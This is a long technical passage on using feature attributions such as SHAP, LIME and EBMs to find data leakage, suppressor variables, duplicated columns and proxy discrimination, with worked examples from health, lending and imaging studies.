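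The researchers chose the suspect features by reviewing all the features before they fitted any model, so the study measures the effect of leakage and does not test whether explanations can find it. DataRobot's rule would almost certainly have missed both suspect features, because it flags a feature at an AUROC of 0.925 and even the models with all 39 features reached only 0.893. H2O's lower threshold of 0.8 would have caught the heart-disease diagnosis only if that diagnosis was at least 60 percentage points more common among people with a heart attack than among the rest.

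The AUROC of 0.84 may still partly reflect leakage. The survey asks whether people have ever had a heart attack, which may also have affected their answers about present health, exercise or difficulty walking. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that traces of medical care remain, for example in the time since the last check-up. Also removing the feature for an earlier stroke lowered the AUROC by about another 0.008. Keeping only 15 features that people can report without having seen a doctor reduced the EBM's AUROC to 0.8225. How much of the original accuracy counts as leakage depends on which features the analyst treats as leaks, and on whether the aim is to find people with an existing heart condition or to predict a first heart attack.

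### SHAP and LIME against exact importances

Because an EBM is additive, an analyst can read its feature importances directly from the model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who also examined how the models treated men and women, used these exact importances to check how well other explanation methods rank the features. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

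| Method | Model explained | Samples | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.884 | 94% |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | EBM | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | EBM | Any number tested | about 0.63 | 81% |

TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values quickly for tree-based models, while KernelSHAP estimates them for any model. The TreeSHAP result is hard to interpret because it describes the XGBoost model rather than the EBM. XGBoost may rely on the features in a slightly different order, so TreeSHAP's ranking could be correct and still not match the EBM's.

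KernelSHAP and LIME explained the EBM itself, so any differences come from the methods. KernelSHAP improved with more samples, which suggests that most of its early error was noise. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the methods define a feature's effect, since an EBM can list the effect of a pair of features separately while SHAP divides it between them. LIME did not improve with more samples. Its ten leading features and the true ten had a Jaccard index of 0.45, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that LIME misidentified roughly half of the strongest features, but this index means that the two lists share about six features, so LIME missed about four of the ten.

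An analyst who checks only LIME's top ten features for leakage could therefore miss a leak that belongs on that list. KernelSHAP gives a much better list with a few hundred samples. The comparison covers only overall rankings on one dataset, so it does not show how accurate either method is for a single person.

### Signs of a leak during training

All the checks so far examine a finished model. Najafi and colleagues propose watching how each feature's influence grows while a neural network trains. At regular intervals they calculate four numbers for each feature, two of which matter most for leakage:

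$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|\,\right] \qquad S_i = \mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The impact $I_i$ of feature $i$ is the average size of the change in the output $f$ for a small change in the feature. Its volatility $S_i$ measures how much that effect varies from row to row. The other two numbers measure curvature and interaction with other features.

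To test the idea, Najafi and colleagues added a noisy copy of the target to a dataset of Californian house prices. The copy's impact rose sharply from the start of training, while the impact of the other features barely grew. Average volatility rose briefly and then fell, which makes sense because the copy has the same effect in every row once the network passes it straight through to the output. They call the copy's immediate dominance an unmistakable fingerprint of leakage.

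Their own experiments give reasons to doubt this. In artificial loan data without a leak, the impact of a simple, legitimate feature also rose first, while two features that mattered only in combination had little impact for about 60 rounds of training. Networks tend to learn strong, simple effects early, whether legitimate or not. The rise and fall in volatility is not specific to leaks either. It also appeared when the researchers planted a feature that predicted prices only in the training rows, and in bicycle-hire data where the network was overfitting. The researchers distinguish a leak from these cases by its near-perfect validation score.

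With the planted copy, R² was 0.996 on both the training and validation rows. Nobody who knows house prices would believe that score. Final impact scores on the original data had a correlation of 0.96 with SHAP importances, so an ordinary importance ranking of the finished model would probably put the copy first. Najafi and colleagues tested only this leak, in one dataset. They did not try the cases where a new signal would be most useful: a rare diagnosis code, a leak spread over several columns, or a moderate leak like the heart-disease question. The method also requires a differentiable model, so it cannot be applied directly to random forests or boosted trees.

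## When an attribution points to the wrong variable

The leakage checks start with the columns that have the largest attributions, on the assumption that those columns are closely linked to the outcome. But a column can have a large attribution without any link to the outcome, and a leaked column can have a small one if the database stores it twice.

Suppose a model estimates how far a disease has raised each patient's blood pressure. Call this rise $z$. The model receives the measured pressure $x_1$ and the normal pressure for someone of the patient's age, $x_2 = d$. The disease is equally common and severe at all ages, so $z$ and $d$ are independent. Then

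$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

This model is exactly right for every patient. It needs the age norm to remove the effect of age from the measured pressure, although $z$ can't be predicted from the norm alone. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) also uses age and blood pressure as an example.

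In a linear model, if replacement values come from all rows, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_j$ its mean. Suppose the mean measured pressure is 130 and the mean norm is 125. A patient with a measured pressure of 150 and a norm of 140 has a rise of 10, which is 5 more than average. The SHAP values are +20 for the measured pressure and -15 for the norm.

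If $z$ and $d$ are normally distributed with equal spread, the norm's mean absolute SHAP value is 71% of the measured pressure's. A suppressor can even rank first. If the outcome is the sum of three signals, and the same $d$ distorts the measurement of each, the best model subtracts $d$ three times, so the importance of $d$ is 2.1 times that of any single measurement.

Other methods also assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives this for LIME, among others, and Haufe and colleagues add that additive models have the same problem. An EBM's curve for the age norm would slope steeply downwards. An analyst who ran the usual checks on this odd curve would find plenty of rows, correct records and no change in treatment. Removing the norm and refitting would lower R² from 1 to 0.5, which also makes the norm look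 like a strong predictor, even though a model fitted to it alone would have an R² of zero.

### Whether attributions can validate data

Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors make current attribution methods unfit for diagnosing data. An expert who rejects a dataset because an irrelevant feature ranks high assumes that important features are statistically associated with the outcome. Common methods don't guarantee this, so the feature may be a harmless suppressor. The same problem affects the search for confounders, since a confounder must be associated with the outcome and attributions cannot establish this.

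One reply, from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), is that attributions can describe either a particular model or the relationships in the data, and that each is useful for different purposes. The blood-pressure model does subtract the age norm, so -15 correctly describes its calculation. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but question what "using" a feature means.

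Their disagreement matters for data checks because the age norm can change in two ways. When a patient grows older, the norm and the measured pressure rise together and the output stays the same, but if a clerk enters the wrong age, only the norm changes and the prediction is off by the full size of the error. If a hospital stored missing norms as zero, the model would output a rise of 150 for the patient above. The large attribution is therefore a good reason to check the column for recording errors, but it is poor evidence of leakage, which requires the column to contain information about the outcome.

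Testing each column's association with the outcome does not fully solve the problem, because some columns are predictive only in combination. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which the label depends on whether two signals have the same sign. Neither signal predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. A rule that credits only individually associated features would exclude both. When a column has a high attribution but predicts nothing alone, an analyst therefore has to consider an interaction as well as suppression.

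For linear models, there is a simple correction, known as the Pattern method, which replaces each coefficient with

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}$$

This gives 1 for the measured pressure and 0 for the age norm. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to non-linear models by fitting a linear model near one case and calculating the covariances from nearby training rows. When they added a suppressor to the two-signal example, their method gave the suppressor almost no credit, while LIME and KernelSHAP gave it substantial credit. The correction needs enough training rows near the case. It also gives zero to a column whose errors would ruin the predictions, so it should accompany ordinary attributions rather than replace them.

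The reply that attributions describe the model also depends on the attribution method being accurate, which is doubtful for images. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The AUROC of networks trained in the first condition fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows that they relied on it. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every network, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the relative importance attributed to that area, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training.

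### Two copies of a leaked column

Suppose a hospital wants to predict the cost of a stay at admission. Its training table contains the severity of the illness, $S$, and the room charge, $L$, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. On standardised scales, the cost is $L + 0.7S$, and the two features are independent and normally distributed. Now suppose the table lists the room charge in both dollars and cents. After standardisation the two columns, $L_1$ and $L_2$, are identical, so the model

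$$\hat f = aL_1 + (1-a)L_2 + 0.7S$$

makes the same predictions for any value of $a$. Many algorithms penalise squared coefficients, which favours an equal split.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Fall in R² after shuffling | Fall in R² after removing and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room charge, stored once | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Each of two copies | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Both copies together | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
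| Severity | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

A fall of more than 1 means the shuffled model does worse than predicting the mean cost for everyone. If the table contains the room charge once, the leak ranks first by every measure. If it contains two copies, each ranks below severity, and removing either has no effect because the model can use the other.

An analyst can expose the leak by treating the copies as a group:

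1. Find columns that correlate strongly or predict one another.
2. Add the group's SHAP values within each row, and only then take absolute values and average over the rows.
3. Shuffle the group's columns in the same order, so that the copies still match.
4. Remove the whole group and refit.

Adding the contributions before taking absolute values, as step 2 does, also helps with suppressors. For the blood-pressure patient, +20 and -15 add up to +5, the combined contribution of both columns, whereas taking absolute values first would give 35. But grouping by correlation will not find every shared leak. The five water readings that jointly determined the "unsafe" label would not form a group, because their problems never coincided.

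Some algorithms divide credit unevenly between similar columns. Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, tends to keep only one of them, and boosted trees tend to favour whichever they split on first. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, no feature ranking can order every pair, match each fitted model and stay the same after retraining. Retraining with a new random seed can reverse the order of two interchangeable features up to half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

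One solution is to average the attributions over at least 25 models, so that interchangeable features get about equal credit. This makes the ranking more stable but can make a leak harder to notice. If the data contains two copies of a room charge that leaks the outcome, each gets about half the credit. A single lasso model may rank one copy first, but an analyst who deletes only that copy leaves the leak in the data.

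### Two kinds of Shapley value

The two main definitions of $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula differ in how they replace the features outside the group $S$:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the case's own values for the features in $S$, $X$ is a random row, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds that row's values for the other features. Interventional values use $v_{\text{int}}$, which draws replacements for the other features from all rows and so breaks the correlations between features. Conditional values use $v_{\text{cond}}$, which draws them only from rows that match the case on $S$ and so preserves the correlations. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

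Consider the model $\hat f = x_1$, which ignores a second feature $x_2$. Both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$.

| | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | $x_1$ | 0 |
| Conditional | $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$ | $\rho x_2/2$ |

If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, conditional values split the credit equally between them, even though the model uses only one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the same effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under the conditional definition because it correlates with the other features.

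Interventional values avoid this, but like partial dependence, they evaluate the model on rows that could not exist. In the hospital-cost example, they would combine one patient's room charge of $900 with another patient's charge of 20,000 cents.

Conditional values reduce the suppressor problem but don't remove it. In the blood-pressure example, if $z$ and $d$ are measured from their means and equally spread, the age norm's credit changes from $-d$ to $(z-d)/4$. Conditional values are also hard to estimate because few rows may match a case on several features at once.

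Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In their first experiment, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults, and they set each applicant's features to the mean one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost true by definition, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model equals the change in output from setting that feature to its mean.

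The second, more informative experiment simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Interventional values did about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

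The two kinds of value therefore suit different data checks.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Would errors in this column change the predictions? | Interventional values |
| Does the model use a leaked column? | Interventional values, added up within groups |
| Can the remaining columns replace a deleted one? | Conditional values that include the deleted column, or a model that predicts it from the rest |
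| Which columns carry information about the outcome? | Conditional values, with suppressors in mind |

For the third question, predicting the deleted column is usually easier, and the resulting accuracy is simpler to interpret than a share of credit.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what an attribution for one case reveals about the model's behaviour near that case. For example, does the output change if a feature moves slightly? Their theorem applies under these conditions:

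- The attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline set of rows.
- They are also linear, meaning that in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case's value, and some baseline rows lie outside the range under study.
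- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with freely bending straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose an analyst uses only the attributions for that case to decide whether the model responds to the feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all possible models that respond, of saying that they do. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that do not respond, of saying that they don't. Then

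$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

This happens because completeness makes an attribution depend on the model's predictions for inputs far from the case. Suppose heart rate is a model's only feature, the patient's rate is 80, and all baseline patients have rates below 75 or above 85. The SHAP value is the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk of the baseline patients.

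| Model | Risk at 75, 80 and 85 | Average baseline risk | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 0 |
| B | 5%, 10%, 15% | 10% | 0 |
| C | 10%, 10%, 10% | 30% | -20 points |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but only B responds to small changes. Model C has a large attribution but does not respond at all. So neither a zero attribution nor a large one on a suspected spurious feature establishes whether the model responds to small changes in it.

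The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions identified the features with the strongest effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs) and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

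These results do not invalidate the leakage checks. A yes/no column such as a "do not resuscitate" order has no nearby values, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also concerns one case at a time, whereas a leakage ranking measures a feature's total influence, averaged over many rows.

### Direct queries

To find out whether a model responds to a feature near a case, an analyst can change the feature repeatedly and record the output. This amounts to drawing part of an individual profile. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with $n$ random queries, a test can avoid false alarms entirely and still have a sensitivity of

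$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the distance the feature may move, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number grows exponentially when features move together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the same settings require roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of 90%.

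The guarantee depends on a limit to the model's slope, and tree-based models have no such limit because their output jumps. A better method for these models is to query once in each gap between neighbouring split points along the feature. The output is constant within each gap, so these queries give the whole profile exactly.

Querying a model shows how it responds to a feature, but not why that feature predicts the outcome. The blood-pressure model, for example, responds as strongly to the age norm as to the measured pressure.

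### Interactions that additive explanations miss

Shapley values can also fail to show how features interact. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equals 1 or -1 with equal probability. For a row where both are 1, the models $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both predict 1, and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. If $x_1$ changes to -1, the prediction falls to -1 in the first model but only to 0 in the second.

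Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, explain this by dividing a model into separate effects for single features, pairs and larger groups. The conditional Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\tilde f_S(x_S)}{|S|}$$

where the sum covers every group $S$ that contains the feature, and $\tilde f_S$ is the effect that belongs to the group as a whole. Each group's effect is split equally among its members, and the total no longer shows which part came from where. Enouen and Liu prove that these values can answer every question about a class of models only if the class has no interactions.

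One suggested check is to train an additive model on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original model, SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it is much less accurate, the original model probably relies on interactions that SHAP values obscure.

| Task and measure | Neural network | Additive model | Additive model with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike hire, variance left unexplained | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
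| Tree species on a plot of land, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

In the bike data, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. In the tree data, altitude and soil type carry overlapping information, since some soils occur only at certain heights. Enouen and Liu show that SHAP values cannot distinguish these two situations. For both tables, an additive model with interactions does at least as well as the network, so an analyst can plot the additive model's terms directly, but the bird classifier has no such substitute.

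Equal accuracy does not prove that two models work in the same way, as the different curves for the Florida defendants showed. Training the additive model to reproduce the original model's predictions, which Enouen and Liu also mention as an option, is more informative. But even a close match can hide a fault. In the example of two hospitals recording weight in different units, a single curve could bend between the kilogram and pound ranges and fit both hospitals well. The additive model would then lose almost no accuracy, even though the original model's individual profiles split into two bundles.

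## Proxy variables

Deleting a column reduces its attribution to zero, but other inputs may still carry the same information. In the breast cancer contest, the image features revealed which range a patient's number fell in. Other inputs can also reveal sensitive attributes such as sex and race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* gives the name on a CV and a person's browsing history as examples. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

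Fairness through unawareness, which means leaving the protected attribute out of the model, offers little protection against discrimination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that if the outcome differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference.

An attribution alone cannot identify a proxy. It measures a feature's influence on the output, but a proxy is also associated with an attribute that may not be in the model. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a formal version of this point, showing that no feature counts as a proxy if the background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute.

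### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define proxy use in two parts. A model uses a proxy for an attribute $Z$ if some part of its calculation, $P$, has an association with $Z$ above one threshold and an influence on the output above another. The two measures are

$$d(P,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(P \mid Z) + H(Z \mid P)}{H(P,Z)} \qquad \iota(P) = \Pr\left[\hat f\left(x, P(x)\right) \ne \hat f\left(x, P(x')\right)\right]$$

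$H(P \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $P$ that remains after learning $Z$, and $H(P,Z)$ is the uncertainty about both together. The association $d$ is 0 if $P$ and $Z$ are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The influence $\iota$ is the chance that the decision for a random person $x$ changes when $P$ takes its value from another random person $x'$ and everything else stays the same.

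Suppose 500 white and 500 black people apply for a loan, and a quarter of them live in each of four postcodes. The northern postcodes, N1 and N2, are 90% white, and the southern ones, S1 and S2, are 90% black. Half the applicants have a high income and half are keen to borrow, regardless of race, postcode or each other. Consider three rules, adapted from examples by Datta and colleagues:

- The north rule approves people with a high income who live in N1 or N2.
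- The mixed rule approves people with a high income who live in N1 or S1.
- The masked rule approves keen applicants from the north and applicants from the south who are not keen.

| Rule | Part examined | Association with race | Influence | Mean absolute SHAP value of postcode | Approved, white and black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Lives in N1 or N2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 45% and 5% |
| Mixed | Lives in N1 or S1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% and 25% |
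| Masked | Lives in N1 or N2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% and 50% |

The postcode has the same SHAP importance under every rule, so ranking features by importance does not distinguish the rules. With thresholds of 0.3 for association and 0.1 for influence, the north and masked rules count as using a proxy, but the mixed rule does not. The masked rule would also pass a comparison of approval rates, although many of its offers to black applicants go to people who are unlikely to accept.

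An association threshold of 0.2 would flag the mixed rule too, because the postcode as a whole has an association of 0.22 with race. This is lower than 0.36 because race does not determine which of the two northern postcodes someone lives in.

To find proxies, Datta and colleagues treat the model as a program and test every expression in it. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss many different expressions that are each weakly influential but have a strong influence together.

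### A second model that predicts the attribute

An analyst can look for candidates in any kind of model by training a second one.

1. Obtain the sensitive attribute for a sample of rows.
2. Train a model to predict it from the main model's other inputs, and measure the AUROC on held-out rows. A value near 0.5 suggests that the inputs reveal little about the attribute.
3. Rank the features of both models with the same attribution method.
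4. List the features that rank high in both.
5. For each feature on the list, compare the main model's effect at each value with the group's share at that value.

Step 5 is necessary because the postcode would lead the second model's ranking and rank high in the main model under all three rules. The partial dependence on postcode distinguishes the north rule from the mixed one:

| Postcode | Share of white applicants | North rule | Mixed rule | Masked rule |
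|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N2 | 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| S1 | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S2 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The north rule follows the racial composition of the postcodes, but the mixed rule does not. The masked rule's average is flat, but its individual profiles run in opposite directions for keen and reluctant applicants, so the analyst needs both.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) relates the attributions of all features to the protected attribute, instead of using that attribute's own Shapley value. One way is to train a classifier to predict race from each applicant's SHAP values. Its AUROC would be 0.9 for the north rule and 0.5 for the mixed rule, which correctly distinguishes the two. It would also be 0.5 for the masked rule, because SHAP splits the interaction equally between postcode and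 keenness, so the SHAP values show only whether the bank approved the loan.

An attribute's own influence ranking can mislead when a model also uses proxies for it. One example is the *Adult* dataset, US census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier analysis that identified marital status and relationship (with values such as "husband") as proxies for sex. These two variables ranked first and third for influence on the income model, while sex ranked ninth.

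### Revealing values and missing demographic data

An overall ranking can miss a proxy that involves only a few people, just as it can miss a rare leak. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore calculates the group's share at each value of a categorical feature, or in each range of a numerical one, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

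where $\pi$ is the group's share of all rows and $B$ is how many times as common the value must be among members as among others. With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the rows and 83% for one that makes up a fifth. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much too strict for small groups. For a group with a 3% share, the value would have to be 614 times as common among members.

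In one simulation, 1% of people had a feature value associated with membership in a group that made up 20% of the population. At the strongest setting, 92% of people with that value belonged to the group, yet the feature's AUROC for predicting membership was 0.51. In the *Adult* data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female.

When many shares are compared, the highest can be large by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval. The test measures only association, and users must choose $B$ themselves. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

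Lenders often do not know their customers' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses, which weakens any test for proxy variables. If the estimate averages 0.9 for members of a racial group and 0.1 for others, a range of values in which 95% of people are members appears to have only 86%. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to compensate. That correction fails for postcodes, because the estimate uses the address.

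### Indirect influence

Adler and colleagues measure how much a model relies on an attribute through all the other columns. They alter the data until the other columns no longer reveal the attribute, run the original model without retraining it, and record the loss of accuracy:

$$\mathrm{II}(j) = \mathrm{acc}(\text{original data}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{data that obscure } j)$$

The method obscures sex in a numerical column, such as working hours, by giving men and women the same distribution while keeping everyone's rank within their own sex. If the 30th percentile is 30 hours for women and 40 for men, everyone at that percentile gets 35. This keeps more of the useful information than shuffling the values would.

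The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same under two methods, for a decision tree trained on the *Adult* data. An older method randomised only the feature itself, while Adler and colleagues also obscured it in the other features.

| Feature | Same after randomising the feature | Same after obscuring it everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Race | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.98 | 0.65 |
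| Marital status | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The direct measure shows no effect of sex on the tree's predictions, but 13% of them changed when sex could no longer be inferred from the other columns. The gap between the two measures is even larger for education, because the data store it twice, once in words and once as a number.

High indirect influence does not prove that the model treats anyone improperly. Working hours affect income and also differ between men and women, so obscuring sex removes some legitimate information about hours. The method also alters one column at a time, so combinations of columns may still reveal the attribute. The ranking can be noisy when the model is poor. Adler and colleagues obtained a usable ranking on German credit data only by counting changed predictions instead of lost accuracy.

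### Proxies made of several features

Suppose a lender's model leaves out age but includes $x_1$, the years since a customer opened a first account, and $x_2$, the customer's age when it was opened. Their sum is the customer's current age. Suppose also that the score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and that the two features are independent and have equal variance.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for proxies among all components of a linear model, where a component may include any fraction of each term:

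$$P = \sum_j \alpha_j \beta_j x_j, \quad 0 \le \alpha_j \le 1 \qquad \mathrm{Asc}(P,Z) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(P)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)} \qquad \mathrm{Infl}(P) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the model's coefficient for variable $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the fraction of that term included in the component. Association is the component's squared correlation with the attribute, and influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

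| Component of the score | Association with age | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 0.4 |

Checking the columns one at a time would find only moderate associations, yet the score contains the customer's exact age.

Yeom and colleagues searched a model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, looking for proxies for the difference between the percentages of black and white residents. This difference had an association of 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions, so the model had strengthened the link. The strongest association for any single variable was 0.73, but a combination of 58 variables reached at least 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Another proxy had an influence of 14.5, because other variables cancelled most of its variation. Allowing the model to use any one variable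 freely therefore made little difference to the result.

Repairing one column can also leave the combined information intact. Instead of deleting the proxy, Sharma adds a correction to it, calculated from the other columns, so that no range of the new column reveals the group too clearly. In a model of Californians' incomes, deleting education lowered the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887, while the stronger corrections with a neural network kept 51 to 89% of what education had added. But the final model also receives the columns that determine the correction, so a flexible model could learn to subtract it and recover the original values. Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses only single-feature proxies.

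### Sex in a heart-attack model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues, whose heart-attack screening study measured the effect of two leaking survey questions, also tested removing sex from a fitted model. They chose one threshold at which their EBM would detect about 85% of all cases. At that threshold, it detected 75.4% of women's cases and 89.0% of men's. The gap in detection rates averaged 0.128 over five random splits and was almost the same for XGBoost (0.127).

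The researchers then set the EBM's curve for sex, and every pair term that included sex, to zero. This cut the average gap to 0.043. When they also equalised the group intercepts, by shifting all the scores for one sex relative to the other, the gap fell to 0.010.

| Version of the EBM | Gap in cases detected | Specificity | Gap in predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.128 | 0.679 | 0.038 |
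| Sex terms weakened | 0.041 | 0.670 | 0.062 |
| Sex terms removed | 0.043 | 0.648 | 0.083 |
| Sex terms removed, intercepts equalised | 0.010 | 0.664 | 0.070 |
| Original with a separate threshold for each sex | 0.013 | 0.663 | 0.070 |

Predictive value is the share of flagged people who have had a heart attack. The full repair nearly doubled the gap in predictive value between men and women, from 0.038 to 0.070, and removing the sex terms alone raised it to 0.083. A flag presumably became less reliable for women because fewer women have had a heart attack and the model now has to flag more women to find the same share of cases.

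In the figures from Bin Tareaf and colleagues, removing the terms that use sex directly eliminated two-thirds of the disparity. This does not support their conclusion that proxy pathways account for most of it. The pathways they point to are pair terms that combine sex with age, general health or smoking, so they use the sex column itself.

The remaining gap in detection may even be reversed, with the model detecting a larger share of women's cases than of men's. The table gives the size of each gap but not its direction. However, the gap in predictive value was 0.062 with weakened sex terms, 0.070 when detection was nearly equal and 0.083 with the terms removed, which suggests that removing them went past the point of equal detection. In either case, nearly equal detection required using each person's sex to adjust the score, which unawareness does not allow.

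### Race in X-rays

An analyst can list the columns in a table that might be proxies, but an image has no named columns to check. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Radiologists generally consider this task almost impossible, but the networks had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

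The researchers could not find the cue. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted reduced the networks' accuracy, but the AUROC stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, one ninth of an image was enough for nearly full accuracy. The networks also succeeded on filtered images that the radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. This information has no single location that a developer could crop out, unlike a hospital tag in a corner.

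These experiments show that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease uses it. Gichoya and colleagues suspect it does, because earlier studies found that diagnostic models perform differently across racial groups. The experimental results may not extend to every kind of scan. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions were less accurate, did not transfer well between hospitals and seemed to rely on known confounders.

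### Faults, legitimate predictors and who decides

One criterion for a proxy, which Weerts and colleagues take from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, is whether a feature predicts the outcome because of its link to the attribute. Their example is a car insurer whose model uses part-time work as a stand-in for sex. Suppose 4% of women and 8% of men make a claim, whatever their working hours, and 60% of women and 20% of men work part-time. With equal numbers of each sex, the claim rate is 5% for part-time workers and 6.7% for full-time workers. The difference disappears within each sex, so working hours predict claims only because they are linked to sex.

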